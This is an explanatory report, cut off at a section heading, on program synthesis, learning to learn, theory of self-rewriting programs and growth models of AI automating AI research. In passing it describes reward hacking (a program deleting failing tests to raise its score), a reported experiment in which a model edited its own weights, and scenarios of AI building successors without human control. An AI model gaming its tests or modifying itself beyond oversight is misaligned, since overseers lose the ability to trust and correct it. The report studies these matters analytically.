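# Program synthesis and learning to learn: their effect on the pace and predictability of AI progress

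## What program synthesis and learning to learn are

In program synthesis, a person specifies what a program should do, and a machine automatically constructs a program that does it. Learning to learn, or meta-learning, uses experience from many tasks to improve how a system learns new ones. Both ideas are decades old. The logician Alonzo Church posed an early version of the synthesis problem in 1957, for circuits rather than software, and by the late 1980s researchers were proposing machines that would search for their own learning procedures.

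Program synthesis and learning to learn matter for the pace of AI progress because AI systems consist of programs and learning procedures. A method that writes better programs or finds better ways to learn can be used to improve the next AI system, and perhaps the one running it. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines might set off an "intelligence explosion". Finding a faster sorting routine falls far short of that, so it is important to specify what each method changes.

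### Program synthesis

A synthesis problem has a specification, a space of candidate programs, and a search through that space. Suppose the specification is three input-output pairs: 1 gives 2, 2 gives 4, and 3 gives 8. Suppose also that the space is every program built from x, whole numbers, ordinary arithmetic, powers and if-then. A crude search lists these programs from the shortest up, runs each on the three inputs, and stops at the first one that fits all three pairs. It rejects x + 1, which fails on the second pair, and 2x, which fails on the third, and soon reaches 2ˣ, which fits.

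But x² − x + 2 also fits, and so does a program that returns 2 for 1, 4 for 2, and 8 for everything else. On the input 4 these three programs return 16, 14 and 8, and the examples give no reason to prefer any of them. Infinitely many programs fit, because (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) equals zero on all three inputs and any multiple of it can be added to a program that fits. The search returned 2ˣ only because it tried short programs first. Choosing it was a guess about what the user meant, and a fourth pair could show that it was wrong. The usual protection is a held-out test, in which the user tries the finished program on examples that were not used in the search.

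This is induction, the inference of a general rule from cases. Deduction starts from a logical formula that covers every possible input. For a program that returns the larger of two numbers x and y, the formula might require that the output equal x or y and be at least as large as both. In 1980 Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger published a method that proves a suitable output always exists and extracts the program from the proof. In this example, the proof splits into the case where x is at most y and the case where it is not, and these become the branches of an if-then-else. The program is correct by construction, but only with respect to the formula, so the proof does not help if the user wrote the wrong formula.

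Counterexample-guided synthesis combines the two approaches. A generator proposes a program that fits the examples so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which the program violates the formula. The generator might begin with "return x". The verifier finds the counterexample x = 1, y = 2, so the generator proposes "return y". The verifier then finds x = 2, y = 1, and the generator proposes the if-then-else. The verifier finds no counterexample to that program, and the loop ends.

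Many problems have neither a formula for the solution nor a known right answer. For example, nobody can write a formula that identifies the best way to train a neural network, but researchers can train a network and measure how well it performs. In such cases the specification is a score to maximise, and an automatic test called an evaluator scores each candidate program. The search keeps the programs that score well, alters them and scores the new versions. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works this way, using language models to propose the alterations. This kind of search returns the best program it has found, but a better one may exist. It can also lead to reward hacking, in which a program raises the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. If failing tests lower the score, a program can raise it by deleting those tests.

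Search takes the most computation. With ten symbols to choose from at each position, there are a trillion strings of twelve symbols and ten trillion of thirteen. Most are nonsense, but a search with no way to rule them out in advance has to test them anyway.

### Learning to learn

Ordinary machine learning changes a system's behaviour but not its learning rule. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved with experience in the 1950s, but their learning algorithms never changed (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*). In learning to learn, an inner loop learns one task, and an outer loop changes how the inner loop learns.

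In one of the simplest examples, the learner must find a hidden number c in each task, starting from a guess w. Its error is ½a(w − c)², where a sets how steeply the error rises as the guess moves away from c. At every step the learner moves downhill by a learning rate η times the slope, so the new guess is w − ηa(w − c). This multiplies the gap w − c by 1 − ηa. If a is fixed at 1, then with η = 0.1 each step leaves 90% of the gap, and ten steps leave about 35%. With η = 1, the learner reaches c in one step. With η = 2.5, it overshoots, and each guess is worse than the last.

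The inner loop is those ten steps on one task. The outer loop runs them on a hundred tasks with different hidden numbers and averages the remaining error. It repeats this with other values of the learning rate η and keeps the value with the lowest average error. The next task has a new c, so only the learning rate carries over to it, not the hundred answers.

What the outer loop learns carries over to a new task only if that task resembles the earlier ones. When a = 3, for example, the same learning rate of 1 multiplies the distance by −2, so the guess ends each step twice as far away as it started. An outer loop can fit its training tasks too closely, just as a synthesised program can fit its examples too closely. A fair test therefore needs new tasks that differ from the old ones in the same ways that tasks in real use will.

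Besides tuning a single number, the outer loop can choose the learner's starting values or the update rule itself. Ren and colleagues trace this line of work to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who applied evolutionary search to learning procedures in 1987, and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who in 1991 added adjustable parameters to the rule that changes a network's connections.

Program synthesis and learning to learn overlap because a learning algorithm is itself a program. The update rule above, for example, is one line of code. If the specification is "leave as little error as possible after ten steps, averaged over these tasks" and the search space is all short update rules, then the outer loop is doing program synthesis against a score. The overlap is partial, since a synthesised sorting routine improves no learner, and tuning one number in a line that a person wrote hardly counts as writing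 a program. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO was an early system that belonged to both fields. It stored its own problem-solving heuristics as pieces of code that it could rewrite and test. According to Ren and colleagues, who follow a criticism made by Schmidhuber, it depended heavily on its user to evaluate these changes by interpreting the results and pruning heuristics that had become useless.

### Language models, weights and scaffolds

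Most of the recent work uses language models, neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets the numbers inside the network, called its weights. A language model alone retains nothing from one call to the next. To turn it into an agent that can pursue a task over many steps, developers add a scaffold: the instructions in its prompt, a memory, tools such as a code interpreter, and the control logic that determines which step happens when. Ren and colleagues write the agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. They count a change to either one as self-improvement only if it lasts and results from the agent's own activity. The pair excludes the plans and notes for a single task, because the agent normally discards them when the task ends.

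Further training, including training on examples that the model itself wrote or graded, changes the model's weights. It takes a lot of computation, and its effects are stable and extend across many tasks. Program synthesis changes the program it is applied to. If that program is the scaffold, the agent behaves differently from then on, but its weights stay the same. A developer can undo the change by restoring the old code. If the program is the training code, the current model does not change, and any benefit appears in its successor.

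Learning to learn is harder to classify, because its two loops change different things. The outer loop may set a learning rate or an update rule, which the inner loop then uses to change weights. A language model also learns new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Ren and colleagues treat it as a form of meta-learning. Here, training is the outer loop and reading the prompt is the inner loop. Reading the prompt changes neither the weights nor the scaffold, so what the model learned is lost when the prompt is gone, unless the scaffold saves it.

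### Four questions about a claimed improvement

Reports of "self-improving AI" cover results of very different weight. Four questions sort them:

1. Did the method produce something better?
2. Was that thing part of an AI system?
3. Did the change persist?
4. Did it make the next improvement easier?

The process is recursive only if the answer to the last question is yes. For a synthesised routine that speeds up a warehouse's deliveries, only the answer to the first question is yes. An agent that corrects its answer halfway through a task improves that answer without changing itself.

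According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a November 2026 preprint describes an experiment in which researchers at six American universities gave a language model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a pool of graded maths problems, and a Python workspace with the training tools switched off. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions under the main protocol. Of the three edits it submitted, the best raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 held-out problems, another gained 4.0 points, and the third made no significant difference. The model therefore sometimes improved itself, but every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate and are not evidence that an edited model is better at editing. The result also covers only one model family and one kind of task, and The Rio Times found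 no independent replication.

A fixed training procedure can raise a learner's score for many rounds, so rising scores alone do not show recursion. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which concerns robots, distinguishes a learner that acts better from a procedure that teaches better. To compare an old training procedure P with a new one P′, the experimenter applies both to the same starting learner L₀ with the same resources and checks whether P′(L₀) outperforms P(L₀). If the starting learners differed, the new procedure's learner might finish ahead only because it started ahead. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of the same field, sets the same requirement and adds independent tests. A better training procedure is still not enough to establish recursion, since it may be unable to improve itself.

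*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a recursive gain in terms of work. An agent must help produce its successor, and the successor must then achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its producer, or a greater one with the same resources. If an agent spends 100 hours of computing on a successor, there is a recursive gain if the successor can make a comparable advance in 80 hours, but not if it needs 100. It is difficult to judge whether two advances are comparable because easy gains tend to come first. A successor that needs 120 hours may still be the better improver, working on a harder problem, which is a good reason to give producer and successor the same problem.

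### Competing meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Many papers use the phrase for almost any loop in which a system modifies itself, but others use narrower definitions. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, reserve "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates, and observe that many current systems carry changes forward without changing those procedures. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the similar criterion of whether a retained change alters how the next improvement is made. It counts the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, as meeting this criterion because each modified agent takes part in the next round of modification. Both definitions are weaker than the fourth question above, because a change can alter the next round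 of improvement and make it worse.

The older sense of "recursive self-improvement" does require a gain. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings in the 2000s did much to establish the term, meant self-improvement that expands the capacity to improve. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the same sense and add that repeated optimisation alone is not enough to show recursive self-improvement.

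Governments use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in yet another sense. AISI's *Technical primer*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" to mean the growing delegation of AI research work to AI systems. It gives "recursive self-improvement" as a common name for the full automation of that work, with no human intervention. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used the phrase in much the same way when he warned a parliamentary committee about systems that could build themselves without human control, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

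Full automation and recursive self-improvement can each happen without the other. A company could automate its whole research process and find that each advance takes more effort than the last, because the remaining problems get harder faster than the machines get better. Improvement could also be recursive with people involved, if AI tools speed up human researchers, who then build better tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for this second case, since improvement can feed on itself through agents, people, automatic tests and computers working together, without any one AI rewriting itself. It reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the version with limited human direction. The sense of recursion that an experiment can test is self-improvement that makes a system better at producing the next improvement, and it is clearer to call full automation "full automation".

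### How researchers measure AI progress

Judging whether any of this speeds up AI progress requires a measure of progress, and three are in common use. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The AI company Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which also covers its unreleased models. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs. Researchers often report how quickly horizons double. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to under five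 months, according to ITPro.

Both kinds of score rise when developers use more computing power, so neither shows how much of a gain came from better methods. Algorithmic efficiency comes closer to showing this because it measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If last year's training method took 100 units of computation to reach some score and this year's takes 25, efficiency has risen fourfold, or doubled twice. Better learning procedures, whether found by a person or a program, should show up in this measure first.

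## What has been proved about program search and self-rewriting

Mathematicians can work out how long one idealised kind of program search takes to find a solution, and how much experience with earlier problems can shorten the search. The machine must be able to test any candidate program and recognise a solution. Most of the theory goes back to a method that the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973.

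### What a search costs

Trying programs one at a time, from the shortest up, has a flaw. Some programs never stop running, and a search that waits for one of them never reaches the next. Levin's universal search avoids this by sharing computing time among all the candidates. Each program p has a prior probability P(p), set before the search begins, and receives that fraction of the time. Under the plain length prior, a program of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its share. (No program may be the beginning of another, or the shares could add up to more than the whole.)

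The search proceeds in rounds, starting with a small time budget T. In each round it runs and tests every program p for at most P(p) × T, and if nothing works, it doubles T. If a program p solves the problem and takes time t(p) to run and test, the search succeeds no later than the first round whose budget reaches t(p)/P(p). Because budgets double, that round's budget is less than twice t(p)/P(p), and the budgets of all earlier rounds add up to less than that. The whole search therefore takes less than four times t(p)/P(p). Ignoring the factor of four, the search time under the length prior is t(p) × 2ⁿ.

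Finding a 40-bit program that runs for one millisecond takes about 1.1 trillion milliseconds, or 35 years. If experience with earlier problems raises the program's probability to that of a 20-bit program, the search takes about 17 minutes, even though the program and its running time are unchanged. In this setting, learning to learn uses an outer loop to improve the prior, which speeds up the inner loop, the search. A 20-bit improvement speeds up the search as much as using a computer a million times faster.

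*The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), written in the mid-1980s, showed that this search takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible method. The result rests on the strong assumption that the prior contains everything the searcher knows about the problem, and that the only way to learn a candidate's running time is to run it. Solomonoff warned that he was not claiming to have solved most of AI, because somebody still has to put the knowledge into the prior.

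Without that assumption, the guarantee is weaker. On a family of problems of growing size, such as factoring longer and longer numbers, universal search is slower than the best program by a factor that doesn't grow with the problem. This factor, roughly 1/P(p), can be enormous. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* quotes Levin: "Only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite." Marcus Hutter later found a search whose slowdown factor is below 5, but it must first search through proofs, which adds a fixed amount of time that may also be enormous.

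### Solomonoff's prior over programs

Ray Solomonoff had proposed a general-purpose prior in 1960. It uses a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, with coin flips as input. The probability of a string x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x. Each n-bit program that produces x contributes 2⁻ⁿ to this probability, so shorter programs contribute more. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by comparing the probability of x followed by 1 with that of x followed by 0. This gives a formal basis to the earlier guess that 2, 4, 8 continues with 16.

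If a b-bit program can describe the random process that generates the data, the method's expected squared prediction errors are guaranteed to sum to less than about 0.35b over the whole infinite sequence. For a 40-bit process the total is below 14, so the errors must eventually become tiny.

Nobody can compute this prior. In a later lecture, *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff compared it to the square root of two, which people can also only approximate, except that they can never put a useful limit on the error when approximating the prior. The prior also depends on the choice of computer, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Solomonoff saw this choice as a useful way to build in existing knowledge, and conceded that a single prior for all problems would work poorly on most of them. So a prior that makes search fast has to come from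 a person or from learning.

### Learning across a sequence of problems

Solomonoff planned a system, which *Abstracts of Selected Publications* calls "The Baby Machine", that would solve simple problems, use the solutions to update its probability distribution, and move on to harder ones. Özkural (2017), in *Gigamachine*, turned this into a concrete design for desktop computers. To update, the system adjusts the probabilities of grammar rules, reuses old solutions, and identifies programming idioms and frequent subprograms. If a subprogram takes 30 bits to write out but only 5 to call by name, storing it saves 25 bits each time a later solution uses it.

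These updates can also slow the search. An earlier system by Schmidhuber and colleagues raised the probability of each successful program by a set learning rate, and a change that suited one problem could hinder the next. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), from 2002, limits this harm. It stores each successful program permanently. On a new problem, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest success and half on fresh programs, which may call the stored code or edit copies of it. A candidate program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that will complete it, so the search can alter how it searches. Schmidhuber shows that OOPS finds a program with running time t and probability P within about 8t/P, ignoring hardware overhead. Splitting the time, doubling the time limit and undoing the effects of failed candidates each multiply the search time by at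 most two.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with thirty disks takes more than a billion moves. When OOPS started with this puzzle, it could not get beyond three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task before the puzzle, writing a given number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It found a short recursive program for that task in about 0.3 days. Within roughly three more days, it found a general program for the Hanoi puzzle that solved every case up to thirty disks. The opening instructions of this program raised the probabilities of instructions from the earlier solution, which made the rest of the program about a thousand times quicker to find.

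This is a real, if small, case of one improvement making the next one easier. It also depended heavily on Schmidhuber, who chose the training task and raised the probabilities of some relevant instructions by hand. He calculated that a language with only the seven instructions the Hanoi solution needs would have given that solution a probability of 1.2 in a million, about 13,000 times the 9.3 in a hundred billion it had after training. OOPS cannot invent easier practice problems for itself, and a badly chosen sequence of problems may take longer than working on the final one directly.

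Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, derive a general limit on how much past data can speed up solving a new task. The logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the data share with the solution, which is roughly the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's description. Twenty shared bits allow a speed-up of about a million times, and there is no speed-up if the data share no information with the solution. The theorem covers only tasks with a reliable test of success. They also argue that large language models can effectively encode probability distributions over programs, so a language model that writes code can serve as a learned prior.

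### The Gödel machine

In universal search and OOPS, the rule that shares out computing time never changes. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a design in which every part of the software is open to revision. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can express statements about itself. It works as follows:

1. **Self-description.** The programmer gives the machine axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code and whatever is known about its environment. This is not circular, since a program can contain the instructions for printing itself.
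2. **Utility function.** A formula defines success, typically as the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Time spent computing, including time spent on proofs, counts as a cost.
3. **Proof search.** One part of the code carries on with ordinary tasks. Another part looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. At first this part uses a version of universal search, applied to programs that write proofs.
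4. **Rewrite.** The machine makes the change only after it has found such a proof. The change may replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, but only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one.

The machine does not have to calculate its utility exactly. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher, for example, the machine may only need to show that the time saved over its lifetime exceeds the short time needed to install the change.

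Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for its searcher to find an alternative. The proof takes only a few lines. If the machine doesn't switch to the new code, it keeps searching, so the utility of not switching already includes the value of every better rewrite it might find later. Proving that switching has higher utility than not switching therefore also proves that it has higher utility than waiting. The same reasoning covers the effects of a rewrite on later rewrites.

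In this theorem, a rewrite is optimal only in comparison with what the current searcher would go on to find, so a mediocre rewrite can be optimal if the searcher is slow enough. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a proof.

A Gödel machine must prove that a change to itself would be an improvement before making it, which is the main reason nobody runs one at scale. To prove that a new training method would improve a neural network, it would need axioms about data and learning that nobody knows how to write. The search for proofs would also take far too much computation. Schmidhuber says universal search is typically slowed by a constant factor of far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to avoid this slowdown, but it would have to find the first proof with the slow searcher. The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof requirement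 and tests its changes instead.

### Four arguments against self-improvement

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. So no procedure can recognise every improvement, but a self-improving system only has to recognise some. For example, the earlier program for returning the larger of two numbers has a simple proof of correctness. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. Running a program is an easy way to decide whether it passes a thousand tests in a second each.

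Gödel's incompleteness results show that a consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so a Gödel machine may have to pass over some useful rewrites because it cannot prove that they are useful. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much in those cases either, but people often adopt improvements on the basis of tests, without proof.

**No-free-lunch theorems.** There are eight ways to assign 0 or 1 to three inputs. Once a learner has seen two of the outputs, two assignments remain, one with 0 as the third output and one with 1. If all eight are equally likely, no learner can predict the third output better than a coin flip, whatever it has learned before. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this reasoning to search and learning in general.

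The weak point is the assumption that all problems are equally likely. Schmidhuber replies that real problems tend to come in related sequences. Teachers set exercises that build on earlier ones, and in optimisation the next task is often to beat the last result. As with the tuned learning rate, experience still helps only on problems that resemble the earlier ones. Experiments are needed to find out how much one problem in AI research resembles the next.

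*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes the "Löbian obstacle" facing an AI system that will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor will also act on proofs, including ones the original has never seen, so the original needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the original has to prove that its own axioms never lead to a falsehood. Löb's theorem prevents this, because a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" only for those X that it can prove anyway. The original could accept a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

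The obstacle depends on the demand for proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts. He did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. *Understanding Trust* sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, but these agents are idealisations too, so the question of when a system can safely rely on its successor remains open. The obstacle limits certainty about successors but does not stop anyone from building them. Löb's theorem does not affect a developer who accepts a new system because it passed its tests, though the tests may miss something.

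**Algorithmic information.** The algorithmic information in a string, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a short program takes no input and prints a much longer program, the longer one contains hardly any more algorithmic information than the short one, because "run the short program" already describes it. One might conclude from this that a program cannot make itself more intelligent.

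The 40-bit example shows what is wrong with that conclusion. Universal search and the test that recognises a solution are both short programs. After 35 years the search finds the answer and stores it. The stored answer adds almost no algorithmic information, since the search and the test had already determined it, but it makes the machine far more useful because the machine can now solve the problem in a millisecond. Achille and Soatto make the same distinction. They observe that a machine could prove a theorem by going through all possible proofs without having studied any mathematics, and they argue that on tasks with a reliable test, the value of learning lies in the time it saves.

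The argument also assumes a closed system, but AI systems take in data. A program without outside data indeed cannot work out facts that its code does not imply, such as how a new chip behaves when it gets hot. To learn such facts, someone or something has to run an experiment, which takes time however clever the program is.

### Constants, rates and dates

None of these arguments rules out self-improvement, and none of the positive theorems shows how fast it would be. The formula for search time shows why constants matter so much, since a thousandfold increase in computing power allows only ten more bits of program length. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limits of computation, might in one minute find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps. He expected a 300-bit program of the same kind to stay out of reach for centuries.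 Any practical system must therefore get most of its bits from a good prior, and no theorem gives the number of bits a particular language model supplies.

Achille and Soatto come closest to giving a rate. They assume that the information shared by two texts of equal length grows as a power β of that length, with β between 0 and 1. If β is ½, training on N tokens (the word fragments that language models process) speeds up finding a solution T steps long by √T − T/(2√N) bits. For a solution of 10,000 steps, the speed-up is 50 bits with ten thousand tokens of training, 95 with a million and 99.5 with a hundred million. Each additional token adds less as the speed-up approaches its ceiling of 100 bits, though longer solutions have higher ceilings. But β has to be measured, and the formula relates the speed-up to the amount of training data rather than to calendar time.

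We also cannot tell from theory when the improvements will run out. Solomonoff pointed out that someone who has searched data for a pattern and found none can never be sure they would not find one in another ten minutes. Likewise, a long, unsuccessful search for better learning methods does not prove that none are left to find. To say anything about dates, Solomonoff had to add assumptions about money, people and computer speed, as he did in a separate growth model in 1985.

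## Growth models of AI that speeds up AI research

I. J. Good argued in 1965, without equations, that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. He defined such a machine as one that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design a better machine. But Good's conclusion doesn't follow, because the gains could shrink. If one machine's successor gains a unit of ability, the next gains half a unit, the one after that a quarter, and so on, then every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches two units. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that there may be no explosion if improvements get harder to find, or if the process runs short of something the machines cannot supply.

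Ray Solomonoff put the idea into equations in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). He assumed that computing power per dollar grows each year by a percentage proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once machines can do computer scientists' work, society can spend a fixed sum each year on adding machines to that community. As computers improve, the same sum buys more machine researchers, who improve computers faster still. Under these equations, the community becomes infinitely large at a definite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equations must fail before then. They also leave out diminishing returns, since a community of a given size finds the next 10% improvement just as easily after computers are a million times better.

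### The growth equation

Most modern models add diminishing returns by adapting an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, R is research input and c is a constant. A can be thought of as the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a fixed quantity of computation. The exponent λ determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling their number doubles the speed if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · R^λ · A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and R is constant, that rate falls by about 30% each time A doubles.

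When people do all the research, a company has to keep hiring to maintain the pace. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same machines, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

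Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Economists usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. The ratio is roughly the number of times that software doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. The doubling times add up to about 15 times the length of the first, so in the model the software becomes infinitely good by then. If λ is still 0.6 but β is 0.7, then r is 0.86 and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last, so the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The table gives the total time in units of the first doubling, with β = 0.6 as the borderline case.

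| Doublings of software | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.7 (r = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 40 | 209 |
| No limit | 14.9 | never | never |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, forty doublings take about five years with β at 0.5, 15 years at 0.6 and 78 years at 0.7. A small error in r can therefore turn a forecast of an explosion into a forecast of a slowdown. Which one is happening is hard to tell from early progress. The first five doublings take about 20 months with β at 0.5 and 26 months at 0.7, and a late product release or a change of benchmark could easily hide that difference.

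Even with r below 1, automation could bring a burst of progress, because R may jump when AI takes over the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least two million researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current systems. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.7, a much smaller jump in research input, tenfold, would immediately make progress four times as fast. Progress would then slow with each doubling, but it would take twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement, to return to its old pace. Real software might well hit some other limit first.

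### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers look for periods of steady progress. If software improves and research input grows, both at constant rates, the added research must be just enough to offset the rising difficulty. r is then software's rate of improvement divided by the growth rate of research input, both measured in doublings per year. For example, r is 1 if both triple every year, and 2 if software improves ninefold a year while research input triples.

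Epoch AI has done much of this work, including a 2024 survey of the methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that the survey found r could be above 1, but on imperfect evidence that varied by field. A later analysis for Epoch AI by Ho and Whitfill covers three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, only the last of which lies entirely above 1.

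In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating without new hardware. The central estimates support this conclusion, but a slowdown is also well within the intervals.

Chan and colleagues average the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which would make each doubling take 76% as long as the last. If progress starts at one doubling every 4.5 months, it becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 also means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if they duplicate any of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu rule out any λ above 1. The pace depends on the difference between λ and β, but only their ratio, r, can be estimated from steady growth rates. If λ is 0.6 and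 r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years instead.

The data behind r are also crude. Ho and Whitfill measure research input by counting the people who published papers in a field, so their estimate depends on where they draw the field's boundaries. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some gains credited to better algorithms may have come from this extra computing power, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, which would make them too low. They measure how efficiently developers train models, but the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently a trained model runs.

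### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the numerator of r, differ even more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, compares more than two hundred models and finds that the computation needed for a given performance fell by about two-thirds a year, a threefold gain in efficiency. The doubling time of 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use, which comes from a later study, amounts to about a sixfold gain a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a February 2026 estimate from Epoch AI of about tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model.

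Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, estimated that the computation needed to match a score another developer has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This "catch-up" progress probably overstates how fast the leaders are improving, because followers can copy known methods and train on the output of stronger models.

If research input triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly assume for the leading companies, annual efficiency gains of 3, 6 and 10 times give an r of 1, 1.6 and 2.1. The choice among published estimates can therefore determine whether a model predicts steady progress or an explosion.

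These annual figures are based on the assumption that a better algorithm helps equally in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho and colleagues had estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations responsible. They removed innovations from a small language model and measured how much more computation it needed without them. Together, the innovations they tested made training less than ten times more efficient. Adding others whose effects they took from the literature, such as better data, brought the total to less than a hundred times.

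Much of the missing progress appeared when the researchers varied model size. The transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, largely replaced the older LSTM after 2017. In their experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the move from LSTMs to early transformers. With everything included, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1 times a year. Measured in doublings, 88% of this came from two changes that help more at larger scales, the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models of 2023.

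Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of algorithmic improvement can depend on the point of comparison. Suppose a developer trains larger and larger models with a design that always needs half the computation of an ordinary transformer. The developer's algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

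If past gains depended on ever larger computers, estimates of r from those years are too high for a feedback loop running on fixed hardware. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they kept buying larger computers, and that with fixed hardware they would look for other kinds, as academic groups already do to some extent. That is plausible, but we have no record of how fast a leading AI company improves its software when its computing power stops growing.

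### Compute for experiments

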